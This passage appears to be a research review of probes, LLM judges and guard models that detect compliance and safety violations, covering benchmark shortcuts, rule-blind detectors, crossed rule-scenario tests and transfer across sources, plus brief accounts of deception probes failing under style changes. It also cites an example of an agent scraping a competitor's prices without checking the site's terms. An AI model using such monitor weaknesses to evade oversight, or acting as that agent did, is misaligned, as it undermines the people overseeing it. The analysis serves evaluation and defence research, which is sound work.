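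ToxicChat shows that writing the text before the verdict isn't always enough to keep a bag-of-words baseline from scoring well. According to Hoover and colleagues, it contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, labelled by human annotators. Yet it has the highest bag-of-words score of the seven, probably because toxic messages tend to contain toxic words. Those words are part of what makes a message toxic, so relying on them isn't necessarily a mistake. Compliance cases are different, because the word "ignored" doesn't make a retention period illegal.

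### ICS on the two usable compliance benchmarks

On IFEval, ICS beats the bag of words by 0.054, but a bag of words is a poor baseline there. Many of the instructions concern things a program can count, and TF-IDF weights aren't designed to record the length or layout of a response. Sadhu and colleagues therefore added a baseline that counts simple features of form. ICS did not beat this baseline in any of the seven categories, in any configuration they tried.

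That comparison means something different from a loss to a bag of words on OmniCompliance, because counting sentences is the right way to check an instruction to use at most three sentences. The result suggests that ICS is bad at detecting violations of simple formal rules, but it is weaker evidence about rules that require judgement.

The FlexBench result depends on the part of the benchmark. On responses judged by a strict standard, ICS scores 0.832 and the bag of words 0.802, but their confidence intervals overlap. Under a loose standard, the bag of words scores higher. On prompts, a refusal direction that used no FlexBench labels does as well as a bag-of-words model trained on those labels, so the language model's general representation of harmfulness may be enough for this task.

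### The DynaBench shortcut disappears on the official split

The bag of words scored 0.982 on DynaBench when Sadhu and colleagues cross-validated it within the test set, repeatedly fitting it on about 434 of the 543 conversations and testing it on the rest. When they fitted it on the benchmark's official training data instead, its F1 on the test conversations was only 0.51 to 0.61, below the 0.66 from flagging every conversation. F1 also depends on the threshold, so the bag of words may have ranked conversations somewhat better than this suggests, but the shortcut is clearly much weaker with the official training data.

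How Hoover and colleagues built the two sets helps explain the difference. For the training data, language models wrote the conversations and GPT-4o then judged them against one rule at a time, whereas for the test data the verdict was decided before the conversation was written. The two sets also share no rules, so words that indicate a violation in one may not indicate one in the other.

DynaBench can still show that a detector adds something if the detector learns from the official training data. Hoover and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 40,000 examples from that data, and its F1 on the test set rose from 26.7% to 75.9%. Word counts can't easily explain that gain, since a bag-of-words model fitted on the official training data did worse than flagging everything. The verdict "unusable" applies to detectors calibrated on part of the test set, as ICS was when it scored 0.784.

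Rachmil and colleagues calibrated the whitening score on GPT-4o's pairs, not on test conversations, so it couldn't learn the test set's wording directly. Its high F1 therefore doesn't come from the shortcut that produced the 0.982. Sadhu and colleagues accept that the bag of words doesn't beat whitening in a direct comparison.

But this doesn't show that whitening detects more than wording. Rachmil and colleagues wrote their calibration pairs for the same rules as the test set. One pair concerns the 15% discount limit from the landscaping conversation, and its violating response offers 20%. The bag-of-words model, however, was fitted on the official training data, which doesn't include the test rules. A fair baseline would be a bag-of-words model fitted on the same GPT-4o pairs as the whitening score, and it might do considerably better.

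The conversations also contain clues that a detector can use without learning from the test set. Sadhu and colleagues ran Latent Policy Guard on the 543 test conversations, and it reached an AUROC of 0.913 when given no policy and 0.681 when given the correct one. They attribute the drop to the guard's 1,024-token limit, because a long policy leaves less room for the conversation. The high score without a policy suggests that many of the violations look wrong even to a reader who doesn't know the policy, and whitening may benefit from the same clues.

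### How to build a cleaner test set

The easiest step is to delete every statement of the outcome, including stored information such as the changed guidelines in CompliBench. OmniCompliance shows that this is not enough if the rest of the text was written with the outcome in mind. Test set builders should therefore also fit word-based models on the scenario alone, the rule alone and any stored information. In SafePyramid, checking only the conversations would have found nothing.

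Another option is to remove the examples whose labels are too easy to predict from their words alone. McKenzie and colleagues did this with their synthetic training data on high-stakes conversations. They trained a bag-of-words model and dropped the examples it classified most confidently, which often contained words like "emergency" or "trivial". After this filtering, the probe still classified a sentence about taking a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes.

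Removing test cases that a bag-of-words model classifies correctly biases the test set against that model. Suppose the model classifies 900 of 1,000 cases correctly, and we remove 800 of those 900. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 50% (100 of the remaining 200) only because of how we chose the cases. A probe that relies on slightly different words could score much higher on the same 200 cases without detecting anything beyond the words. A fair comparison would need a new word-based model, fitted after the filtering.

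If a program can calculate the labels, the text can be written before the verdict is set, which reverses the usual order. For the deletion rule, a writer who doesn't know the limit could describe a company that kept data for two hundred days. A program would then choose a limit of ninety or four hundred days at random and calculate the verdict. The writer couldn't hint at the verdict because it wouldn't have been set yet. This works only for rules that reduce to a calculation, and many real rules use terms such as "reasonable" or "necessary".

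Matched pairs can extend the idea to other rules by presenting the same scenario with two rules that lead to opposite verdicts, so the scenario's words alone can't predict the label. The rule's wording could still predict it if one rule always permits and the other always prohibits, so a good design also has to balance the two verdicts under each rule, as the crossed rule-and-scenario set in the next section does. On the SafePyramid cases that Sadhu and colleagues matched for wording, every word-based feature fell to 0.500.

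## Does the probe read the rule or only the scenario?

ICS ranks cases equally well with or without the rule. When the verdict depends on both the rule and the scenario, ICS does little better than guessing. Sadhu and colleagues call this failure rule blindness, meaning that a detector's verdict stays the same when the governing rule is removed or changed.

### Deleting the rule

Sadhu and colleagues rebuilt ICS on three altered versions of the OmniCompliance cases. They deleted the rule in the first, replaced it with the rule from a different case in the same domain in the second, and replaced it with a rule from another domain in the third. To check that the test could detect a loss, they also rebuilt ICS on cases that kept the rule but not the scenario.

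| Text given to the probe | Mean AUROC of ICS | Domains with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule and scenario | 0.952 | |
| Scenario without a rule | 0.955 | 0 of 20 |
| Scenario with a shuffled rule | 0.955 | 0 of 20 |
| Scenario with a rule from another domain | 0.955 | 0 of 20 |
| Rule without a scenario | 0.563 | 19 of 20 |

Deleting the rule, the only change tested on four further models, had almost the same effect. AUROC fell by 0.0015 on Llama-3.2-3B, 0.0020 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.0027 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.0035 on Qwen3-8B. The drop was significant in two of twenty domains for each Qwen model and in none for the Llama models. The larger models may therefore use the rule slightly, but too little to matter in practice.

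Two further checks gave the same result. Sadhu and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give compliance verdicts, which raised its accuracy from 67% to 93%, but deleting the rule still caused no significant drop in any of the six domains they tested. They also used real professional codes for finance, law and medicine, in case the result was due to the rules in OmniCompliance. Deleting these codes changed AUROC by less than 0.001.

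However, the deletion results partly reflect the test cases. The wording of the scenarios in OmniCompliance reveals most of the verdicts, so even a person who understood every rule might do about as well without seeing them. Each condition also had its own probe, so the original probe may have partly used the rule while the one built without it used other clues. A decisive test needs cases in which changing the rule changes the verdict.

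### Why changing only the rule is not a clean test

The obvious way to build such cases is to keep the scenario and change the rule, such as the time limit in the deletion example. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does this for image moderation, measuring whether a guard changes its decision when the policy changes and the image doesn't.

Sadhu and colleagues built 208 such pairs, each with one real scenario, a rule that permits the conduct and a rule that prohibits it. ICS, using its direction from OmniCompliance, had an AUROC of 0.502. Probes refitted on the pairs did much better, with logistic regression reaching 0.874 on Llama-3.2-1B and 0.943 on Llama-3.1-8B.

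Those high scores don't show that the refitted probes apply the rule. Every permissive rule in the set is paired with a compliant verdict and every prohibitive rule with a violation, so a detector can succeed by recognising permissive language without using the scenario. Sadhu and colleagues say they worded the rules to remove such cues, but a simple baseline that used cues in the rule still scored 0.71.

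The results for LLM judges are also hard to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B ranked the two cases correctly in 86.5% of pairs, compared with 46.2% for GPT-4o with the same prompt and 22.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. It would be surprising if the smallest of these models were the best at applying the rules. ICS's failure is easier to interpret because it did not detect even the shortcut.

### Crossing two rules with two scenarios

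The repair is to combine two rules with two scenarios so that each rule and each scenario appears once with each verdict. In an example from Sadhu and colleagues, a bank may apply simplified customer checks to a dormant account if the balance is below a limit. Under rule A, the limit is $1,000 for retail accounts and $5,000 for institutional accounts. Rule B swaps the two limits. One scenario describes a dormant retail account and the other a dormant institutional account, both with a balance of $2,500. If the bank applies the simplified checks, the verdicts are:

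| | Retail account, $2,500 | Institutional account, $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A: retail limit $1,000, institutional limit $5,000 | violation | compliant |
| Rule B: retail limit $5,000, institutional limit $1,000 | compliant | violation |

Each rule and each scenario appears in one violation and one compliant case, so neither the rule nor the scenario alone determines the verdict. To get all four verdicts right, a detector has to identify the type of account, find the limit for that type and compare it with the balance.

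Even a detector that receives both texts will fail if it scores them separately and adds the results. Suppose that its risk score is

score = r(rule) + s(scenario)

Ranking the cases under rule A correctly requires s(retail) > s(institutional), and ranking those under rule B correctly requires the opposite. Ranking the retail cases correctly requires r(A) > r(B), and ranking the institutional cases correctly requires r(B) > r(A). For any values of s and r, at most two of these four comparisons can be right, and the AUROC within the set is exactly 0.5.

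For example, suppose rule A adds 1 to the score and rule B adds 3, while the retail scenario adds 2 and the institutional one adds 0. Both violations then score 3 and the compliant cases score 1 and 5, so each violation ranks above one compliant case and below the other.

For ICS to succeed, the language model must already have combined the rule and the scenario by the last token. If the activation merely added information about one to information about the other, no choice of weights would let a linear probe do better than chance.

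Sadhu and colleagues wrote 200 such sets in eight domains, 800 cases in total, and used a program to calculate the verdicts. They inspected 45 of the sets by hand and found only small language errors, in four sets. But every verdict depends on comparing a number with a limit, so the benchmark covers a narrow kind of rule. A detector that fails here might be bad at comparing numbers but still able to apply other rules, such as one that forbids sharing medical records with advertisers.

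### Results on the 200 sets

| Detector | AUROC | Sets with all four verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.500 | 0% |
| ICS with its original direction, on three models | 0.50 to 0.54 | 0% to 3.5% |
| Best refitted probe (small neural network on Qwen3-8B) | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50 to 0.52 | 0% to 0.5% |
| Latent Policy Guard | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Whitening score | 0.498 | 0% |
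| Llama-3.1-8B as a judge, one-token verdict | 0.507 | 0% |
| The same judge, reasoning step by step | 0.849 | 74.4% |

Random verdicts would get all four cases right in (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%, of sets. Many detectors fall below this because their verdicts aren't random. A detector that gives a scenario the same verdict under both rules gets one of the two wrong, so it can't get a whole set right.

Of these detectors, ICS, Latent Policy Guard and the one-token judge had all scored above 0.90 on OmniCompliance, so those scores didn't depend on being able to combine a rule with a scenario. The whitening result is less informative because Sadhu and colleagues used the method's published categories and thresholds, which come from other policies. A version calibrated on these rules might do better.

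Larger models seem to combine the rule and the scenario to some extent. Every refitted probe stayed near 0.50 on Llama-3.2-1B, but logistic regression reached 0.616 on Llama-3.1-8B. Logistic regression is linear, so the activations must already have contained some information about how the rule applied to the scenario. The 0.670 on Qwen3-8B is harder to interpret because it came from a neural network probe, which can combine the two texts itself.

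Sadhu and colleagues also tried to repair ICS on the ordinary OmniCompliance cases. They calibrated it on contrasts in which the rule varied but the conduct sounded equally bad, and removed the part of the direction that it shared with refusal. AUROC fell to 0.605, and the repaired direction did worse than random directions in nineteen of the twenty domains. Deleting the rule still made no difference. Another probe detected whether the rule was on the same topic as the scenario, with an AUROC of 0.90, but this information was unrelated to the verdict. The activations therefore contain information about the rule, but not in a form that ICS can use to judge compliance.

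The step-by-step result shows that the cases are solvable, but it comes from one prompt, one random seed and only forty sets. The judge got 74.4% of sets entirely right (95% confidence interval 58.9% to 85.4%), which corresponds to 29 of 39, so one set was probably dropped from the count. The judge also used far more computation when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered with a single token, so the comparison doesn't show that written reasoning is necessary. A larger model might do well with a one-token verdict, or a probe might work at a different layer.

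### A guard that cites the right clause but ignores its content

Some guards can't apply a rule because they never receive it. Sadhu and colleagues include Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard in this group because both classify texts by a fixed list of harms, and they treat the guards' failure as a limit of their design. Qwen3Guard's AUROC of 0.515 doesn't quite fit that account, since a guard that saw only the scenario would score it identically under both rules and get exactly 0.500. An appendix also describes giving these guards the rule as a policy in some tests. Either way, their results are weak evidence about guards designed for custom rules.

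According to *LPG* (2026), Latent Policy Guard compresses its reasoning about the user's intent and the supplied policies into a few internal vectors instead of writing it out, which makes it about five times faster than the strongest reasoning guard it was compared with. If the compression preserves the reasoning, the guard should do well on the crossed sets.

To find out why it didn't, Sadhu and colleagues gave the guard 200 violations from the crossed sets, each with a list of policies containing the violated rule and four irrelevant rules from other domains. The guard flagged 182. They then changed the lists and counted how many verdicts changed.

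| Change to the list | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove the violated rule | 44.5% |
| Replace it with the version that permits the conduct | 7.1% |
| Put the rules in a different order | 7.5% |
| Add more irrelevant rules | 2.7% |

Replacing the rule should have changed every verdict, but it changed only a few, about as many as reordering the list did. In the bank example, a probe that behaved this way would flag a $2,500 retail account when the limit is $1,000 and usually still flag it when the limit is $5,000.

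The guard nevertheless cited the correct position of the violated rule in 91% to 95% of cases. This was easier than reaching the correct verdict, because the other rules came from different domains. The guard could find the one banking rule just by matching its topic to the scenario, but the verdict required comparing the balance with the right limit.

The 44.5% also complicates the claim by Sadhu and colleagues that deleting the rule leaves accuracy unchanged for every detector they tested. Latent Policy Guard responds to whether a relevant rule is present, even though it mostly ignores what the rule permits. Other guards respond to removal unreliably. In a similar test reported in *LPG*, removing the violated policy changed the verdict to safe in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 36% for DynaGuard-8B.

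A changed verdict doesn't prove understanding either. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes an agent that tried to collect a competitor's prices without checking the website's terms of service. Claude Haiku judged this unsafe when the policy said "must not" but safe when it said "is prohibited from", which means the same thing. In another case, GPT-5.4-mini correctly changed its verdict on a borderline marketing email when a strict policy became lenient. A good test therefore needs both rewordings that should not change the verdict and changes in meaning that should reverse it.

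Newer guards may do better. The guard in *AdaGuard* (2026) writes an analysis before it names the violated rules, which resembles the judge that succeeded by reasoning step by step. Its four-billion-parameter version is 71.8% accurate on DynaBench, but ordinary accuracy doesn't measure whether its verdicts depend on the rule, so the crossed test would have to be run on it too.

### Is a general violation signal enough?

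A company may not need a detector that applies each rule. Most rules forbid conduct that also sounds bad, so a detector of general wrongdoing should usually be right. The OmniCompliance results support this, since nearly the same direction works in all twenty domains.

How much this costs depends on how often the rule reverses the verdict that the scenario suggests. Suppose that a detector is right 90.3% of the time when the two agree, which is the accuracy of ICS with a midpoint threshold, and only 9.7% of the time when they conflict. If they conflict in 1% of cases, its overall accuracy is

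0.99 × 90.3% + 0.01 × 9.7% ≈ 89.5%

That is a negligible loss. If they conflict in 20% of cases, accuracy falls to about 74%. None of the studies discussed here measured how often such conflicts occur in real compliance work.

Conflicts are also unlikely to be spread evenly, because one change to a retention limit can reverse the verdict on many records. Exceptions can reverse a verdict even when the policy stays the same. In one policy from *SafePyramid*, a rule no longer applies if the user supplies a business registration number and the adviser confirms it in the same turn.

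The objection is therefore reasonable for a tool that ranks cases for human review, if the rules are stable and forbid conduct that usually sounds bad. It is weak for a tool that must enforce numerical limits or exceptions, because a bank employee could describe the $2,500 account in the same neutral words whether or not the checks broke the rule.

### When legitimate cases resemble violations

Experiments by Schwarz suggest how a general signal can fail in practice. They use harmful and harmless requests without written rules, but they test a similar weakness. In each of five models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, Schwarz computed a difference of means from a hundred harmful and a hundred ordinary requests. Schwarz then applied each probe unchanged to pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic, such as adapting malware for an attack and analysing it during an authorised investigation.

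On the main set of seventy pairs, AUROC ranged from 0.701 to 0.860, compared with at least 0.996 on the broad data. Thresholds meant to catch about 95% of harmful requests blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. With the Llama model, the threshold blocked 69 of 70. The same thresholds blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a standard test for excessive blocking.

The probes still detected part of the difference. In 83% to 93% of pairs, the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner. Bag-of-words models fitted on the same broad data scored only 0.535 to 0.567 on these pairs, so the activations contained useful information that word counts missed. But scores also varied between pairs, probably because some topics sound more dangerous than others. A harmless request about malware could therefore outscore a harmful request about a milder subject.

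Training on matched pairs largely solved this problem. On the three models tested, AUROC rose to between 0.980 and 0.995, far above the 0.670 that refitted probes reached on the crossed rules. But the matched requests still differed in wording, and a bag-of-words model trained on them reached 0.955. The crossed sets remove those wording cues. Schwarz rightly treats the two studies as convergent evidence, not as a replication.

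### Putting the rule outside the model

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) uses activations only to detect what is happening in a conversation, and a separate program applies the rule. Its small neural network recognises 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, discussing taxation or asking someone to click on a link. The network learned from 300 examples of each element, so the method isn't training-free.

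A rule is then a logical formula. The rule for detecting scammers who pose as a tax authority is

alarm = threat AND taxation

An organisation that wants an alarm only when payment is also involved can add "AND payment tools" to the rule. A conversation with a threat about taxes but no mention of payment then stops triggering the alarm, without retraining. The verdict necessarily depends on the rule because the program calculates it from the rule.

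Rozenfeld and colleagues tested the method on nine kinds of misuse with Mistral-7B. It averaged an AUROC of 0.99, with a false positive rate close to zero on harmless conversations about similar topics. A classifier trained on whole categories of misuse reached 0.97 with a false positive rate of 7%. However, their method flagged 8.8% of ordinary conversations from a public collection. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the nine test sets, which may have made detection easier than it would be in real use.

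Sadhu and colleagues cite this work as another report of rule blindness, but it supports a narrower claim, that detectors trained on broad categories raise too many false alarms. The main experiments keep the rules fixed, so they don't show how accurate the system remains after someone rewrites the rules.

The bank example shows what the method would still need. With elements for the two account types and for balances above $1,000 and above $5,000, the rule could be written as

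violation = simplified checks AND ((retail AND above $1,000) OR (institutional AND above $5,000))

Swapping the limits in the formula would correctly reverse all four verdicts. But the network would first need training to recognise whether a balance exceeds each limit, and a new limit of $3,000 would require another element with its own training examples. The method also records only whether an element occurs in the conversation, so if a conversation mentions both a retail and an institutional account, the formula can't match each balance to its account. For rules like this, it would be simpler to extract the account type and balance from the record and have the program compare the numbers.

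## How far does a calibrated probe carry to new scenarios?

ICS ranks cases about unfamiliar rules and subjects almost as well as familiar ones, as long as the texts come from the same collection. It does much worse on texts from other sources, and on a few of them it ranks violations as safer than compliant cases.

A new scenario can differ from the calibration examples in topic, such as medical records instead of bank accounts, or in text format, such as chat transcripts instead of case summaries. The property being detected can also change, as when a probe calibrated on harmful requests has to detect bad financial advice. Most transfer tests change several of these at once, so it is often hard to tell why a probe failed.

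### New rules and domains in the same collection

The smallest change of scenario is a new rule in a familiar domain. In the main test of ICS, 68% of the test cases share a rule with the calibration cases, so the probe could have learned what violations of those rules look like. Sadhu and colleagues therefore tested ICS only on cases whose rules did not appear in calibration. Over the nineteen domains where this was possible, the average AUROC was 0.962, compared with 0.956 for all the test cases. Eight of those domains had thirty or fewer such cases, and each had an AUROC of exactly 1.0, which raises the average. In the domain of fundamental rights, AUROC fell from 0.909 to 0.731, but only 31 cases remained.

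A new domain makes little difference either. Sadhu and colleagues tested the direction from each of the twenty domains on each of the other nineteen, a total of 380 combinations. The average AUROC was 0.943, compared with 0.952 when the direction and test cases came from the same domain, and no combination fell below 0.79. A direction from health privacy cases can therefore rank cryptocurrency cases well, although a threshold carries over much less reliably than a ranking.

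### How similar are the twenty directions?

Transfer is easy within this collection because the twenty directions largely overlap. Sadhu and colleagues measure the overlap with the participation ratio, which estimates how many separate directions a set of vectors effectively contains. The usual formula starts from a table of the cosines between every pair of directions. The eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on of this table show how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each of a set of perpendicular axes. The ratio is

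(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the cosine between two directions is c, the eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c, so the ratio is 2/(1 + c²). The ratio is 1 for identical directions, 1.22 for a cosine of 0.8, and 2 for perpendicular directions.

On Llama-3.2-1B, the ratio for the twenty compliance directions is 1.47, while random directions give 18.0. For twenty directions, the formula becomes

400 / (20 + 380m)

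where m is the average squared cosine between two different directions. A ratio of 1.47 requires an m of about 0.66, or a typical cosine of about 0.81. This is only an estimate, because Sadhu and colleagues don't state their formula, and the usual one would give 19.8 for random directions.

The directions overlap less on larger models. The ratio is 3.52 on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.24 on Qwen3-8B, which corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees. Yet moving to another domain lowers AUROC by only 0.012 and 0.020 on these models. Two directions this far apart can still rank cases similarly if they differ mainly along dimensions where the activations hardly vary. The twenty directions are nearly one direction on the smallest model, but on the larger models the safer claim is that they give nearly the same rankings.

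The shared direction is mostly distinct from the refusal direction. On Llama-3.2-1B, the cosine between the two is 0.151, which is an angle of about 81 degrees. The small overlap is almost certainly real, because cosines between random directions in 2,048 dimensions have a standard deviation of only 1/√2048, or 0.022.

All twenty domains come from one collection, in which the same search agent summarised every case in the same layout. The 0.943 therefore measures how well ICS works on new topics when the format and the writer stay the same. *Rift* (2026) reports a similar result for deception. A probe trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B to detect lies about one field of knowledge, such as geography, had an AUROC of 1.0 on lies about the other fields. The lies all followed one template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template. *Rift* leaves other formats to future work.

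### Calibrating on ten sources and testing on the eleventh

A harder test is to hold out an entire source, as in the earlier experiment with eleven sources. Four of these concern compliance (OmniCompliance and the three TRIDENT sets of professional questions), and the other seven are safety benchmarks. The last column of the table gives the AUROC of ICS when the calibration and test cases come from the same source.

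| Held-out source | ICS | Bag of words | Random directions | ICS calibrated on the same source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniCompliance | 0.783 | 0.523 | 0.538 | 0.976 |
| TRIDENT finance | 0.737 | 0.836 | 0.587 | 0.837 |
| TRIDENT law | 0.549 | 0.865 | 0.555 | 0.777 |
| TRIDENT medicine | 0.917 | 0.937 | 0.627 | 0.916 |
| ToxicChat | 0.706 | 0.674 | 0.546 | 0.846 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.708 | 0.725 | 0.549 | 0.898 |
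| Aegis 1.0 | 0.639 | 0.685 | 0.529 | 0.833 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.694 | 0.661 | 0.512 | 0.780 |
| WildGuard | 0.718 | 0.623 | 0.559 | 0.864 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.550 | 0.800 |
| BeaverTails | 0.820 | 0.703 | 0.574 | 0.810 |
| Mean | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.557 | 0.849 |

ICS and the bag of words have the same average score, and both do far better than random directions. ICS scores higher on five sources and lower on six. It leads by 0.26 on OmniCompliance and by an average of 0.025 on the seven safety benchmarks, while the bag of words leads by an average of 0.145 on the three TRIDENT sets. Without OmniCompliance, the bag of words would have the higher average, at 0.749 to 0.723.

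The TRIDENT results show why holding out one source can be a weaker test than it sounds. When law is held out, finance and medicine are still used for calibration. If all three sets use similar phrases for acceptable and unacceptable answers, a bag-of-words model can learn those phrases from finance and medicine and use them to classify the law answers.

ICS uses the same calibration texts but does no better than random directions on law, probably because it has only one direction for all ten sources. Directions computed from finance alone and medicine alone score 0.689 and 0.676 on law, but the direction from each safety benchmark scores below 0.5. Averaging them can cancel the useful part. A bag-of-words model gives each word its own weight, so it can learn some words from TRIDENT and others from the safety benchmarks without much conflict.

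### Did the OmniCompliance test remove the word cues?

In Sadhu and colleagues' own results, a bag-of-words model calibrated within each OmniCompliance domain still reaches 0.896, so word cues remain in the texts even with the outcomes deleted. This contradicts their argument that the lead of 0.26 on OmniCompliance is the more revealing result because the deletion had removed the lexical shortcuts. A model can't learn these cues from jailbreak prompts and professional advice.

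The lead is still evidence for using activations, though of a different kind. A case summary about records kept without permission may share few words with a request for help with a crime, but a language model can represent both as descriptions of wrongdoing. ICS can therefore transfer some information between sources with different vocabularies, which word counts cannot do.

That information may not be specific to compliance. On OmniCompliance, the sentiment direction, which separates good film reviews from bad ones, scores 0.914 and the refusal direction scores 0.863, both higher than this pooled direction. The comparison isn't exact, because the tests used different samples and may have used different labels to choose layers, but it gives no reason to prefer the pooled direction to the sentiment direction.

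Sadhu and colleagues also say that 0.783 is higher than the deployed guards' scores on these cases, citing 0.689 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.697 for SIREN, a trained probe for harmful content. The Llama Guard 3 figure comes from its weaker mode, which screens the case as if a user had written it. It reaches 0.749 when it classifies the case as a response. More importantly, Qwen3Guard reaches 0.908 on OmniCompliance without any compliance examples, so the held-out version of ICS beats only some of the guards.

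### From compliance to safety and back

Transfer is harder still when every source of one type is held out. When Sadhu and colleagues calibrated ICS on the four compliance sources and tested it on the seven safety benchmarks, the AUROC averaged 0.552 and was between 0.50 and 0.60 on every benchmark. When they calibrated it on the safety benchmarks and tested it on the compliance sources, the average was 0.476.

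Both averages look close to chance, but the second combines very different results. The safety direction scored 0.784 on OmniCompliance, 0.294 on TRIDENT finance and 0.314 on TRIDENT law. The average implies a score of about 0.51 on TRIDENT medicine, although Sadhu and colleagues say the direction scored below chance on all three TRIDENT sets.

An AUROC of 0.294 is below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reversing the sign of the score would raise it to 0.706, so the direction separates the two classes but ranks the violations as safer. One possible explanation is that a good answer to an improper request mentions the wrongdoing when refusing, while a bad answer helps in a calm tone. A direction that responds to alarming content would then flag the good answer. A company would need labelled cases from the new source to know that it should reverse the score.

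ICS reached 0.784 on OmniCompliance with only the safety benchmarks and 0.783 with the three TRIDENT sets added. The TRIDENT sets, which are the other compliance sources, therefore did not help it detect violations in OmniCompliance, so the grouping is also open to question.

### Should a company calibrate within the same family?

Sadhu and colleagues conclude that directions transfer within a family (compliance or safety) but not between families, and they advise users to calibrate on the family they will monitor. They tested directions from each of the eleven sources on every source. The average AUROC is 0.849 when calibration and test cases come from the same source, 0.70 when they come from different sources in the same family, and 0.53 when they come from different families.

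The same results give the advice little support when we average them separately for OmniCompliance, TRIDENT and the safety benchmarks. The table leaves out tests on the source that supplied the direction, except for OmniCompliance, which is the only source in its group.

| Direction from | Tested on OmniCompliance | Tested on TRIDENT | Tested on safety benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniCompliance | 0.975 (same source) | 0.489 | 0.637 |
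| TRIDENT | 0.593 | 0.801 | 0.527 |
| Safety benchmarks | 0.739 | 0.434 | 0.709 |

Directions from safety benchmarks rank OmniCompliance cases better than directions from TRIDENT do, even though OmniCompliance and TRIDENT are officially in the same family. The OmniCompliance direction also works better on the safety benchmarks than on TRIDENT, where it is no better than chance. Moving OmniCompliance into the safety family separates the families more clearly, raising the average within families from 0.70 to 0.71 and lowering the average between them from 0.53 to 0.49.

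The direction from Aegis 1.0, a safety benchmark, scores 0.875 on OmniCompliance, the highest of any direction from another source. It scores only 0.833 on Aegis itself, but with about 160 test texts per source, a difference that small could easily be chance. Sadhu and colleagues also write that the best all-round direction, from OpenAI Moderation, fails on the opposite family. It scores 0.823 on OmniCompliance.

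Text format may explain part of this pattern. Directions from four of the safety benchmarks where ICS scores only the user's prompt reach 0.81 to 0.88 on OmniCompliance. Directions from the two that combine a prompt with a response, PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, reach only 0.65 and 0.56. A harmful prompt and a case summary both state the wrongdoing directly, whereas the label on a prompt with a response can depend on how the model answered. WildGuard is an exception, because ICS scores only its prompts but its direction reaches just 0.62.

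A company that wants to monitor case records but has no labelled ones would therefore do better to calibrate on harmful prompts than on professional advice, even though professional advice sounds closer to case records. How violations show up in the text matters more than whether the two families share a legal or professional subject.

### Tests on sources outside the pool

Sadhu and colleagues also tested ICS on seven datasets that share no texts or collection process with the eleven sources. They compared directions from the whole pool, from its compliance sources and from its safety sources.

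| Dataset | Whole pool | Compliance sources | Safety sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair clauses in terms of service | 0.612 | 0.515 | 0.688 |
| European Court of Human Rights cases | 0.420 | 0.413 | 0.518 |
| Harmful prompts: WildJailbreak | 0.687 | 0.499 | 0.767 |
| Harmful prompts: XSTest | 0.855 | 0.502 | 0.931 |
| Harmful prompts: JailbreakBench | 0.624 | 0.486 | 0.649 |
| Complying or refusing responses: LLM-LAT | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.980 |
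| Complying or refusing responses: SORRY-Bench | 0.691 | 0.751 | 0.536 |

The compliance direction doesn't detect harmful prompts at all, and it is close to chance on unfair clauses. But it is excellent or fairly good at separating answers where a model went along with a request from refusals. Three of its four sources are TRIDENT sets, so it may mainly detect refusal in the professional answers too. A direction labelled "compliance" may therefore have little to do with complying with a law.

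The safety direction does better than the other direction on unfair clauses, as it did on OmniCompliance. Sadhu and colleagues consider the result on court cases inconclusive because the cases are much longer than the 512-token limit, so the unfair clauses are the only usable legal texts in the test. Even the score of 0.688 is hard to attribute to the probe, since they report no bag-of-words score for these datasets.

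### Larger models do slightly better

The held-out test with eleven sources used Llama-3.2-1B and averaged 0.728. When Sadhu and colleagues repeated it on larger models, the average rose to 0.761 on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.758 on Llama-3.1-8B. TRIDENT law remained the weakest source.

They conclude that transfer doesn't depend on the model's capacity, because larger models also do better when calibrated on the test source. The difference between the two conditions was 0.121 on the smallest model, 0.098 on the middle one and 0.111 on the largest, so it doesn't shrink steadily as models get larger. However, a bag-of-words model doesn't use the language model, so its average should stay at 0.728. ICS is then ahead by about 0.03 on both larger models, and the exact tie in the abstract applies only to the smallest. It is unknown whether that lead would remain without OmniCompliance or grow on much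 larger models.

### When only the text format changes

Work on other properties can help separate the causes of failure. *Grounding Probes* (2026) studies probes that detect hallucinations, statements that the source material doesn't support. It trains the probes on one benchmark, RAGTruth, and tests them on another, HaluEval, without retraining. AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries.

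The property was roughly the same throughout, so the differences between tasks suggest that format matters. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which probably explains part of the drop on HaluEval's dialogue. But RAGTruth does contain summaries, and the probes scored 0.10 to 0.17 lower on HaluEval's summaries than on RAGTruth's. So two datasets can use the same name for a task even though their texts are quite different.

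In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained logistic regression probes to tell whether Gemma 3 models had been told to answer factual questions honestly or falsely. On new questions in the original style, AUROC was at least 0.998 on models of 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Kumar then changed only the style of the answers, telling the models to use one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate, a child or a robot. Average AUROC fell to 0.652, 0.759, 0.609 and 0.485, respectively.

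Training on more varied texts seemed to solve the problem. When Kumar added training examples in four of the styles and tested the probe on the other four, AUROC on the largest model rose from 0.485 to 0.983. Kumar concludes that the probe originally failed because its training data was too narrow.

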